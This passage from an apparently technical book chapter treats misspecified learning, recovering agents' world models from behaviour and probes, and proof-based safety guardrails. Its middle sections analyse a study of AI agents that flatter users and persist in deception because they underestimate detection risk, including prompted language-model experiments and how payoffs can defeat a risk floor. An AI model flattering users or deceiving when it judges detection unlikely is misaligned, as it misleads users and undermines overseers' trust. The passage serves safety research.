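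Game theorists have studied such situations since the 1980s under the name "self-confirming equilibrium". *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) stresses that a self-confirming equilibrium does not require a misspecified model. The robot's family of models may well include the true value of 0.0005, but the robot never collects the data that would favour it.

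### The best action under the best-fitting model

A misspecified learner has a further problem, because the model that fits best may depend on what the learner does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a paper that *Econometrica* published in 2016, defined the points where such a learner can come to rest. Let $U(a,\theta)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ if the model with parameter $\theta$ is right. In the simplest case, an action $a^*$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a $\theta^*$ such that

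$$a^* \in \arg\max_a U(a,\theta^*), \qquad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta D\big(P^*(\cdot\mid a^*)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid a^*)\big).$$

In words, the action is the best one under the model, and no other model in the family fits the data from that action better. The second condition applies Berk's result about where beliefs settle to data that the learner's own action produces. The full definition also allows a mix of actions and several models that fit equally well. Always taking the road with a believed fall rate of 0.05 meets both conditions, because the road is the best choice at that rate and every fall rate fits the road data perfectly.

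If a learner settles on one action, that action must be a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the concept to problems where each action also changes the state, as in reinforcement learning.

An example in their 2026 chapter shows how a learner can move away from the truth by reasoning correctly. A worker's average output is ability plus effort, multiplied by an unknown rate of return. The worker is certain that their ability is 2, but it is 1. Let the true return be 1 and the cost of effort $a$ be $a^2/2$, so that the best effort equals the return. At an effort of 1, average output is 2. The worker expected it to be three times the return, and so infers that the return is 0.67. The worker cuts effort to 0.67, produces 1.67, concludes that the return is 0.625, and cuts effort again. Effort settles at 0.618, where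 predicted and actual average output are both 1.618, so average output no longer reveals the error.

Some learners never settle on one action. In another example, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The true demand curve is not among those the seller considers. While the seller charges 2, the best-fitting curve predicts 10 sales at the high price, so the seller expects revenue to rise from 68 to 100. The seller raises the price, finds few buyers, and returns to the low price. In the long run, the seller charges the high price in one period out of 36. Here the predictions do fail, and anyone who kept a record would notice, but no curve the seller considers fits the sales at both prices.

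*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) introduced a looser concept to cover behaviour of this kind. The procedure starts with all the actions and keeps only those that are the best choice under some model that best fits the data from some mix of the remaining actions. It repeats this step until no more actions are removed, and the actions left are "rationalizable". Esponda and Pouzo proved that a learner can take an action infinitely often only if it is in this set. The converse doesn't hold, so the set limits lasting behaviour without predicting it.

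### Honesty and flattery as opposites

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to AI systems that flatter their users by agreeing with false beliefs. The agent in the paper chooses between a flattering and an honest answer, and its goal is the user's approval. Its family of models has a single parameter, $\theta$, the chance that a user approves of a flattering answer. The chance that a user approves of an honest answer is fixed at $1-\theta$, so the agent can't represent a world in which users often approve of both.

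If a share $\pi$ of its answers are flattering, and the true approval rates are $p_S$ for flattery and $p_H$ for honesty, the best-fitting value is

$$\theta = \pi\, p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

The agent flatters if this is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of flattery 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time.

| Flattering answers so far | Best-fitting $\theta$ | Predicted approval of honesty | Next answer |
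|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 40% | Flattering |
| 90% | 0.56 | 44% | Flattering |
| 75% | 0.50 | 50% | Either |
| 50% | 0.40 | 60% | Honest |
| 0% | 0.20 | 80% | Honest |

Honesty and flattery are both self-sustaining habits, and the switch between them comes at 75% flattery. An agent that knew both rates would choose honesty, at 80%, over flattery, at 60%.

The flattering agent is harder to correct than the robot on the road. The robot's data fit every fall rate, so a good reason to expect a lower one would be enough to make it take the bridge. The flattering agent's data single out 0.60, so even if someone persuaded it that honesty pays, a few more rounds of mostly flattering data could return it to that estimate. Occasional honest answers don't help much either. When one answer in ten is honest, the agent sees users approve of 80% of its honest answers, compared with the 44% it predicts,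 and it still flatters.

Xu and colleagues find that honesty is the only rationalizable action when users approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. If both rates are below one half, the agent cannot settle on either. For example, if users approve of flattery 20% of the time and honesty 40% of the time, an agent that has only flattered expects 80% approval for honesty and switches. Once most of its data come from honest answers, it expects 60% approval for flattery and switches back. The same mathematics applies to a system that confuses fluent answers with accurate ones.

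The threshold of one half comes from assuming that the two rates add up to 100%, but in the example they add up to 140%. Nobody has shown that a real system makes this mistake. The comparison with a correct model also doesn't separate the effect of the wrong assumption from the effect of not knowing the rates, because the agent in the benchmark already knows both approval rates. A learner with a separate parameter for each rate could also get stuck if it started out pessimistic about honesty and never tried it.

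### An agent that cannot represent the risk of detection

In the second model, the agent chooses between honesty, worth a certain 10, and deception, worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone detects it. (These are the figures from the experiments.) Deception is the better choice if the chance of detection is below

$$\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)} = 0.45.$$

The agent can only represent chances of being caught within a fixed range. If the range stops at 0.1 and the true chance is 0.9, its best-fitting value stays at 0.1 however often it gets caught. It keeps deceiving because it expects an average payoff of 80, but the actual average is −80. Xu and colleagues call this "locked-in" deception. An agent whose range starts above 0.45 is always honest, even where nobody would detect a lie.

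If the agent considers detection probabilities from 0.1 to 0.6, it can stay honest, but only because it may happen to expect a high risk and gets no evidence about detection while it is honest. Xu and colleagues also count deception as rationalizable in this case. That classification overstates the long-run danger, because a Bayesian learner that kept deceiving would find that 0.6 fits the evidence best and would stop deceiving.

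The locked-in agent's predictions fail nearly every time it acts, so it is not self-confirming in the way the robot is. The betting monitor with a threshold of 20 would raise an alarm after two detections in a row, since each multiplies the stake by 9. The agent keeps its model because its model family contains no better one.

### Tests on six language models

In more than 30,000 trials, Xu and colleagues tested both predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Each model's instructions included a record of its last ten choices and their results. The models could learn only from this record, because the researchers did not retrain them.

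In the first experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to either agree or correct the user. It was told to maximise a user satisfaction score of 0 or 1. The researchers tested 100 combinations of approval rates for agreeing and for correcting, with ten runs of 50 rounds each, and counted the model's choices in the last ten rounds. The typical share of flattering answers was close to zero where the theory allows only honesty, and the models flattered nearly all the time where it allows only flattery. When both approval rates were above one half, the results varied widely, and in some runs the model kept flattering. The models switched between the two answers most often when both rates were below one half.

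This matches the theory's four regions, but so would a much simpler rule, which is to keep giving the same kind of answer while it gets approval more than half the time, and otherwise try the other. A system that follows this rule needs no belief about how honesty and flattery are related. The short record is another possible cause. After ten flattering answers in a row, it contains nothing about honesty, so even a learner with a good family of models might not switch. Xu and colleagues say their results rule out a correct world model. The results do show that the models often failed to act on the true approval rates, but nobody had told the models those rates.

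A more direct test would be to have the language model predict approval rates. If it treats honesty and flattery as opposites, it should predict 40% approval for honest answers after a run of flattering answers with 60% approval, and 10% after a run with 90%.

The second experiment used the payoffs above and set the true chance of detection at 11 levels from 0 to 1. The "overconfident" models deceived almost 100% of the time, even when detection was certain, while the "pessimistic" ones almost never did, even when detection was impossible. A third group deceived less as the chance of detection rose, but often still deceived some of the time when it was above 0.45.

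The researchers wrote the models' beliefs into their instructions. They told the overconfident models that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They told the third group to use the observed frequency, but never a figure below 0.10 or above 0.60. The experiment therefore shows that language models will act as such an agent when told to, but it provides little evidence about whether they hold such beliefs otherwise. The pessimistic instructions also included a goal, "Safety is your highest priority", so that group's honesty may not be due to its risk estimate.

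### When a learner gives up a wrong model

The learners described so far each keep to one family of models, but people and engineers sometimes replace theirs. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a learner that uses one model but keeps a rival in reserve. After each outcome, the learner compares the probabilities that the two models assigned to all the data so far. It switches when the ratio of the rival's probability to the current model's passes a threshold.

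Ba proved that a wrong model can survive every possible rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using it has some chance of settling into. Suppose the flattering agent also considers a rival model with the correct approval rates, 60% for flattery and 80% for honesty. As long as the agent only flatters, both models predict 60% approval, so the likelihood ratio stays at one and the agent never switches. If one answer in ten is honest, the logarithm of the ratio grows by about 0.03 per answer in the rival's favor, and the ratio should pass a threshold of 20 after about 100 answers. The locked-in deceiver would drop its model after two detections if it considered a rival with a detection risk of 0.9. Its deception therefore lasts only if it never considers such a rival, which is a strong assumption about a capable agent.

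The survival result holds only if the learner starts close to the self-confirming belief. If it starts out less committed to that belief, there is always some rival model that will make it switch. A learner that considers only models of the same form as its own, such as other values of $\theta$, can also keep a model that a slightly different kind of rival would have displaced.

Ba finds the same asymmetry in an application to investment as in the bridge example. Extreme pessimists about the stock market stay out of it and learn nothing, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

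Which models last depends on payoffs as well as accuracy. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, by Fudenberg and Lanzani, models spread through a population when they lead to actions with higher payoffs, so a new model that fits the data better can die out if it leads to a worse choice. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) applies a similar test of actual payoffs to settings where the result depends on what others do. A developer who keeps whichever agent gets the most reward is also selecting by payoff, and can't assume that this agent has the most accurate model.

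### Exploration, richer models and built-in pessimism

The simplest remedy is for the robot to use the bridge now and then. If its estimate of 0.05 comes from one fall in 20 crossings, it needs 80 more without a fall to bring the estimate down to 0.01. If the true chance of a fall is 0.0005 per crossing, the risk of a fall during that trial is 4%. But if the original estimate is right, the risk is 98%, and the robot can't know in advance which is the case. A verifier that shared the estimate and applied the owner's 10% limit to the trial would allow only two crossings, which would help keep both the robot's model and its own wrong if the estimate was too high.

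Exploration has to be frequent enough to change the best-fitting model, so the flattering agent would have to answer honestly more than a quarter of the time. The deceptive agent can learn the chance of detection only by deceiving someone, so its exploration is itself harmful. Making the learner value information is not enough either. Esponda and Pouzo show that, under a mild condition, if a far-sighted learner's behaviour settles, it settles on an equilibrium that is also one for a learner that cares only about the next payoff. By then, the far-sighted learner expects to learn nothing more from the actions it takes.

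A richer family of models removes errors such as treating honesty and flattery as opposites, but it doesn't guarantee learning. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider a Bayesian learner whose family contains the truth. An advertiser spends $x$, average sales are $\alpha + \beta x$, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. If both are 10 and spending $x$ costs $x^2/2$, the best budget is 10. An advertiser who believes that average sales are $26 + 8x$ will spend 8 and expect to sell 90. That is the true average at that budget, so its sales don't reveal the error. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) gives the formula for a curve of such wrong beliefs.

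Each small change in the advertiser's beliefs changes the budget, which gives some information about the slope, but too little to find its true value. The information from each choice grows with the square of the distance between that choice and the average of past choices. As the beliefs settle, the budget varies less and less, and the total information about the slope stays finite. Kaji and colleagues prove that for a broad class of smooth decision rules, the learner almost never finds the true values. They apply the result to AI agents that maximise a fixed objective in each period. The result does not cover an advertiser who also varies the budget at random by a fixed amount, which would reveal the slope but reduce profit.

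Ba shows that if a learner compares its model with an unlimited number of alternatives, one of them may fit the noise so well that the learner abandons even the true model. A higher threshold for switching guards against this, but it also makes the learner keep a wrong model for longer.

Xu and colleagues propose narrowing the agent's family of models rather than enriching it, so that the agent can't represent a low risk of detection. One way is to give the component that estimates risk a minimum output. They argue that safety then depends on the agent's prior beliefs and no longer on its circumstances. However, the minimum needed depends on the payoffs. A minimum of 0.5 keeps the agent honest when a successful deception is worth 100, because the agent deceives only if it estimates the risk to be below 0.45. If a deception worth 1,000 becomes available, that threshold rises to 0.9, and the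 same agent deceives.

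## Recovering an agent's world model from outside

An agent with a self-confirming model never gathers the data that would correct it, but someone else may have it. An owner with good accident records for the bridge could see that a robot's estimate of a 0.001 chance of falling was wrong, if the owner knew the estimate. If the agent has no table of probabilities that an outsider can read, the outsider has to infer its beliefs from its choices or from the activity inside its network.

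### The point where a choice switches

A single choice reveals little about what the robot believes. If the penalty for a fall is 100 and the bridge saves time worth 1, the robot will choose the bridge whether it puts the probability of a fall at 0.001 or 0.009. The owner can learn more by raising the penalty until the robot switches to the road. A robot that puts the probability at 0.02 will switch when the penalty exceeds 50, while one that puts it at 0.001 will switch only when the penalty exceeds 1,000.

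*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the same idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. The inference requires the outsider to know what the agent wants. In an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), someone's choice of restaurant may reflect either a false belief about which places are open or a preference.

Richens and colleagues get a similar switch without numerical payoffs by giving the agent a goal with two ways to achieve it. For the bridge, the first way is to turn on a green light and then make 100 crossings with at most $r$ falls. The second is to turn on a red light and then make 100 crossings with more than $r$ falls. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely to succeed, and the colour of the light shows its choice.

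A robot whose belief is 0.02 assigns a 13% chance to no falls, 40% to at most one and 68% to at most two, so it chooses red when $r$ is 0 or 1 and green when $r$ is 2. Switching between $r = 1$ and $r = 2$ implies a belief between about 0.017 and 0.027. A robot whose belief is 0.001 assigns a 90% chance to no falls and chooses green even when $r$ is 0, which shows that its belief is below 0.007. The outsider needs to see only the first action, so no robot has to cross the bridge and risk getting parcels wet.

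Let $p$ be the true probability of the transition and $\hat p$ the estimate from the switching point. Suppose that on every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error in the recovered probabilities shrinks as the goals get longer, even if the agent often fails at them. But if an agent is good only at reaching a state with its very next action, there is a proof that no procedure can extract even a rough bound on the probabilities from its choices.

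They also tested the method in cases the theorem doesn't cover. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the formula.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This matters for safety because it excludes a fall from which the robot never returns. The original proof also assumed that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* drops this second assumption but requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that is allowed to fail half the time could choose its light by tossing a coin.

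The same paper gives a simpler pair of goals, which are one crossing that ends in a fall and $m$ crossings in a row without one. A robot that believes the chance of a fall per crossing is 0.02 prefers the second goal as long as $m$ is at most 193. For a robot that believes the chance is 0.001, the limit is 6,904. The goals refer to what happens, not to what the robot senses. If they referred only to the robot's observations, a robot with poor sensors could do as well as possible without knowing how often it falls.

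### Recovering the truth or recovering the belief

The theorem recovers the real environment from an agent that succeeds, so it is of limited use to an outsider who suspects that the agent's model is wrong. If the true chance of a fall is 0.02 per crossing but the robot believes it is 0.001, the robot bets on no falls in 100 crossings. That bet succeeds 13% of the time, while the opposite bet would succeed 87% of the time. The robot's failure rate relative to the better bet is 85%, which is too high for the theorem to give a tight bound.

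Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent is instead assumed to be nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, true or false, with the same error bound. A verifier needs this version to detect a wrong $P_A$, but its assumption is harder to justify. The verifier can measure how often the robot succeeds, but cannot directly measure how well the robot's choices follow from beliefs that nobody has seen. If the robot plans badly, the procedure will attribute to the robot a false belief that it doesn't have.

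### Certifying one transition at a time

An imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate low on every goal, because failures compound over long goals. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% as often as the best agent, it succeeds at most 0.5% as often at doing the task 50 times without a failure. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *World Models in Pieces* to show that, for agents that respond only to the current state and goal, no low failure rate can be guaranteed across all goals once goals can be arbitrarily long. They therefore test the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time.

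Their paired goals are narrower: exactly $r$ falls in $n$ crossings, or exactly $r+1$. An ideal agent switches to the smaller number once $(r+1)/(n+1)$ exceeds its probability of a fall. If the agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on these goals, and $\delta$ is below one half, the estimate satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

Lu and colleagues call $n$ the depth of the goal, although a goal with $n$ crossings has $2n+1$ sub-goals by the formal count. For a true probability of 0.02 and a failure rate of 0.01, a depth of 499 gives an error of at most 0.0012, which is small enough to tell 0.02 from 0.001. A depth of 49 gives an error of at most 0.010, which is too large to do so. At that depth, the possible switching points are 0.02 apart. A robot that believes the probability is 0.001 yields an estimate of 0.01. A robot that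 believes it is 0.02 may yield the same estimate, because it is exactly indifferent at the first switching point.

Even the deeper test could not support the owner's certificate, which requires a chance of a fall below about 0.00105. Distinguishing a belief of 0.0010 from one of 0.0011 would require an error below 0.00005 and goals with more than 10,000 crossings. Longer goals also don't reduce the second term of the bound, which allows an error of up to 0.0065 at a failure rate of 0.2.

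In a simulated environment with 20 states, goals of depth 100 and a permitted failure rate of 0.01, the new bound was 0.0035 above the average measured error, and the older bound was 0.0531 above it. But only 7.3% of the transitions passed the test at this setting, compared with 40.2% when the permitted failure rate was 0.15. The error comparison included only transitions with true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so it would have left out a fall with a probability of 0.02.

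The researchers also built a maze with 625 cells. The agent reliably fetched a key and reached a door when they placed both along certified transitions, but it kept walking into walls when they placed a pen and paper among uncertified transitions.

### A test that needs the answer

The algorithm needs a transition's true probability to decide whether the transition passes. It computes the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices and checks whether the supplied value falls within it. Lu and colleagues knew the true probability because they had built the environments, but the owner of the bridge has only an estimate.

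Suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.02 and the verifier tests two robots at depth 499 with a permitted failure rate of 0.01. Each robot chooses perfectly according to its own belief.

| Robot's belief | Range that fits its choices | Verifier supplies 0.02 | Verifier supplies 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0178 to 0.0202 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.001 | 0 to 0.0020 | Fail | Pass |

If the verifier wrongly supplies 0.001, a robot that also believes 0.001 passes and a robot with the correct figure fails. The algorithm tests only whether $P_A$ agrees with $P_V$, so when it reports 0.001 as its estimate, it appears to confirm the verifier's figure even though that figure is wrong. Agreement is good evidence that both are right if the verifier's figure comes from independent measurements, but very weak evidence if the robot and the verifier learned it from the same records.

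The paper describes the supplied probability as an external reference that could come from a simulator, logged data or targeted experiments. It limits the certificate to transitions that someone can check in a trusted test environment, and it lists a version that does not require the true probability as future work.

The middle column of the table does not depend on the verifier's figure. An outsider who assumes that the robot acts consistently on its beliefs can therefore learn what those beliefs are without knowing anything about the bridge. The verifier needs to know about the bridge only to say that the beliefs are correct.

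### When a false model fits the behaviour

An observer who assumes that an agent is competent can end up with a false model of the world. If the robot takes the bridge when the penalty for a fall is 100, the observer will infer a chance of a fall below 0.01 and may take this to be the bridge's actual risk, even if the true chance is 0.02. Lu and colleagues proved that a model under which a failing agent looks competent must differ from the true environment by some minimum amount. This minimum increases with the size of the failure and decreases with the depth of the goals.

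Lu and colleagues also state that such a model can always be constructed, but their proof assumes this, and it is not always true. If someone tells the robot to switch on the green light and it switches on the red one, no belief about the bridge explains that. Still, a false model will fit many ordinary failures. The robot may really believe that model, or it may have the right model and plan badly. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about transitions that fail their test.

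An agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs, even when it performs well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In ordinary patients, treatment A works 40% of the time and treatment B 60%. The AI correctly predicts these rates and how the results vary with blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one possible internal model, the AI expects A to work in 20% of these patients and B in 80%, while under another it expects 80% for A and 40% for B. Both models make the same predictions about ordinary patients, so someone who has only watched the AI treat ordinary patients can't know which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

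The example doesn't contradict the recovery theorems, because its observer only watches and cannot give the AI new goals. But better questions about ordinary patients might not help, since the two models differ in what they predict after an outside change. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that covers this case. If an agent still does nearly as well as possible after every such local change, its responses determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The outsider has to see those responses to recover the model this way.

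### What a probe can find

A verifier with access to the agent's network can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some feature of the environment from those activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, used probes to read object positions from a language model's activations.

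If a probe can tell from the robot's activations whether the bridge is wet, the information must be present in the network. But the probe doesn't show whether the robot's choices depend on that information, or what probability the robot assigns to falling on wet planks.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose stricter criteria in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. One is that a network counts as having learned a representation only if an equally simple probe could not read the same feature from the raw input. If one of the robot's inputs is a moisture reading, finding "wet" in its activations shows very little about what it has learned. The condition also matters for language models, because simple counts of which words occur together already roughly encode facts such as which capital belongs to which country.

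Researchers test whether the network uses the representation by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this test can be circular because it assumes the agent will respond coherently to the change, which already presupposes a causal model. Li and colleagues restrict their definition to the state of the world and leave the effects of actions for later work, so a representation could meet all their criteria without containing the probabilities that make up $P_A$.

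A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which two hidden quantities determine the input. A linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once the network had about 100 units. A wide network computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth target.

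Their remedy includes predicting the activations from the hidden quantities, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. In the random network, the quantities accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the activations. In two trained networks they accounted for 78% and 99%, although ordinary probes scored a perfect 1.000 on both. These two networks differed only in that training had penalised large weights in the second. Kutluozen and colleagues applied this and two related tests to six widely used vision models, which scored better than random features but far from what would be expected of a representation that mainly encodes the chosen quantities. However, a network that encodes a quantity faithfully along a curve also scores badly, so a low score does not prove that the quantity is missing.

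Researchers often compare a probe with a control. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), for example, reports each probe's error relative to that of a control trained on shuffled labels. This comparison shows whether the probe does better than chance, but the random network would pass it too.

Probes have one advantage over paired goals. If an agent knows the bridge well but plans badly, its choices reflect only part of what it knows, but its activations may still reveal the rest. However, someone has to choose the feature and label the training examples, so a probe can test only for concepts its designer already has.

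### Good predictions from the wrong structure

Another approach is to test whether a network that predicts well has learned the structure behind its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) did this in the board game Othello by replacing a network's chosen move with another legal one. A network trained on synthetic games carried on almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

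In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated planetary systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The best-fitting formula was different for each of five samples of planetary systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

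Their Othello results suggest that such networks instead learn enough about the board for the task they were trained on. After extra training to reconstruct the board, a network often got the pieces wrong but kept the list of legal moves correct. A probe might not have revealed this, because several different descriptions of the board may be readable from the same activations, and Vafa and colleagues note that an ordinary probe cannot show which one the network uses.

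The failure with the planets resulted at least partly from design choices. Vafa's transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a few simple changes, such as representing nearby positions similarly, were enough for a transformer to learn the Newtonian model. The transformer learned the local forces when it was given a short stretch of past positions, but with a long stretch it learned the overall geometry of the orbit, as Kepler had.

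Both kinds of model can predict an orbit, but only the one with forces would be much use for predicting what happens if somebody pushes the planet. Vafa and colleagues could tell that the transformer's formulas were nonsense because they had simulated the orbits with Newton's law. Verifiers have no such law to compare with in most places where agents work.

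## Safety proofs that rest on the verifier's model

A verifier that cannot recover an agent's beliefs may still be able to use its own model of the world to prove that the agent's actions are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing that model down in full, in an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI".

### A model, a specification and a proof

The safety specification defines which effects of an AI system are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system always meets this specification in the stated world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that the system violates it.

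In the formal version, the world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification $\psi$ turns a policy $\pi$ and a world model into a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. In the bridge example, $\pi$ could be the rule "always take the bridge", $m$ could be a model with a 0.001 chance of a fall, and $\psi$ could be the chance of any fall in 100 crossings. As before, the bridge passes the owner's test in this model.

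That certificate is false if the true chance is 0.02. The definition therefore also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more effects than will occur.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof's dependence on its model, partly because tests depend on assumptions too. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. An engineer with a written world model would at least have to state an assumption about how other drivers behave, which a regulator could dispute.

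They also think a readable model of the world may be easier to produce than a readable agent, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This comparison may not extend to physical tasks such as crossing a river, because people wrote the rules of chess but nobody has a complete set of rules for those tasks.

### Where the model could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

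| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written by a machine, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
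| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A level 5 proof would suit some narrow requirements. The verifier needs no model of the bridge to prove that the robot's software never commands more than 1 metre per second. But that proof cannot show that the robot will stay out of the river.

Level 4 is extremely ambitious, and even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

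"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models and verifiers on separate scales. The verifier scale runs from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. A high verifier rank does not compensate for a poor world model. A short, readable proof about a simulator at level 1 of the world-model scale would establish only that the agent is safe in the simulator.

### Why the model should allow too much

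A world model can be vague and still support a true certificate. If $\psi$ is a probability of harm and the true environment $P^*$ is one of the possibilities in $m$, then

$$\psi(\pi, P^*) \le \max_{P \in m} \psi(\pi, P).$$

If a verifier's set of possible world models includes the correct one, a safety proof that holds for the worst case in the set also holds for the real world. Engineers use the same idea in robust control when they design a controller for a range of machines.

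The chance of a fall on the bridge is 0.001 per crossing on dry days and 0.096 on wet ones. Suppose the verifier has good records for dry days and none for wet ones. If its model allows any chance from 0 to 1 on wet days, it must refuse every policy that crosses on those days. But it can still approve a robot that crosses only when the planks are dry, and certify that the robot's chance of falling at least once in 100 crossings is 9.5%. That certificate is true even though the model has no information about how dangerous the bridge is when wet.

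Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people with a list of ways they might behave, without probabilities, because human behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable. The verifier would check the specification against each behaviour on the list. If a pedestrian on the bridge may step left, step right or stand still, the robot has to be safe in all three cases. But if the list includes a pedestrian who pushes the robot into the river, the verifier can't certify any crossing as safe. It therefore has to leave some behaviour out, and the certificate does not cover people who behave that way.

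A footnote in the proposal considers occasional model errors. If the model has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of error at each step, a policy proven to meet the specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Keeping it at 95% over 10,000 steps requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.000005 or less. Showing that the error rate is this low would take a very long record. Even then, an average error rate may not apply to plans an agent selected because they pass verification.

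### A bound from many theories

Instead of relying on a single model, a verifier can consider many and weigh them by the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues designed a guardrail that does this, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if harm is too likely. The guardrail has a list of theories, each of which gives a probability for every observation and for harm after every action. It starts with a prior weight on each theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

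The weighted average of the theories' harm probabilities can be too low, because the true theory may have little weight. The highest harm probability on the list would be safe to use, but then one absurd theory could block everything. Bengio and colleagues use the highest probability among the theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories by current weight, and keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior weight, and $K_t$ the set of theories kept after $t$ observations. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

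$$P_t(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in K_t} P_t(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

at every time $t$ and for every proposed action $x$, where $P_t$ takes account of the data so far.

The proof works like the one for betting monitors. If a theory is true, the expected value of one divided by its weight never increases, so the chance that the weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. While the weight stays above that level, the true theory remains in the set, and the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set cannot be lower than the true one. The proof does not require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

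Suppose the guardrail considers fall rates of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.1, with equal prior weights, and sets $\alpha$ at 0.016, which is low enough for a 95% guarantee. After 100 crossings without a fall, the weighted average is 0.0034. But the theory of 0.02 still has 13% of the weight, so the guardrail uses 0.02 and refuses the bridge under the owner's rule. It drops that theory and accepts the bridge only after 215 crossings without a fall. If the true rate is 0.02, the chance of 215 crossings without a fall is 1.3%. The guardrail would not have permitted those crossings, so the record has to come from somewhere else.

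### If the true theory is missing

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list and has positive prior weight. If $P(\tau^*)$ is zero, no positive $\alpha$ is small enough. Suppose the list contains only 0.001 and 0.1, but the true rate is 0.02. As in the earlier example with these two candidates, the weight eventually moves to 0.001. The guardrail then drops 0.1 and approves the bridge using an estimate that is a twentieth of the true rate. More data would shift even more weight to 0.001.

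Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this behaviour for independent observations. The guardrail then limits only the harm that the closest theories predict, which may be less than the harm that happens. These theories may also predict too much harm. If the list contained 0.001 and 0.03, the weight would settle on 0.03 and the estimate would be safe. But without access to the truth, a verifier cannot determine whether its estimate is too low or too high.

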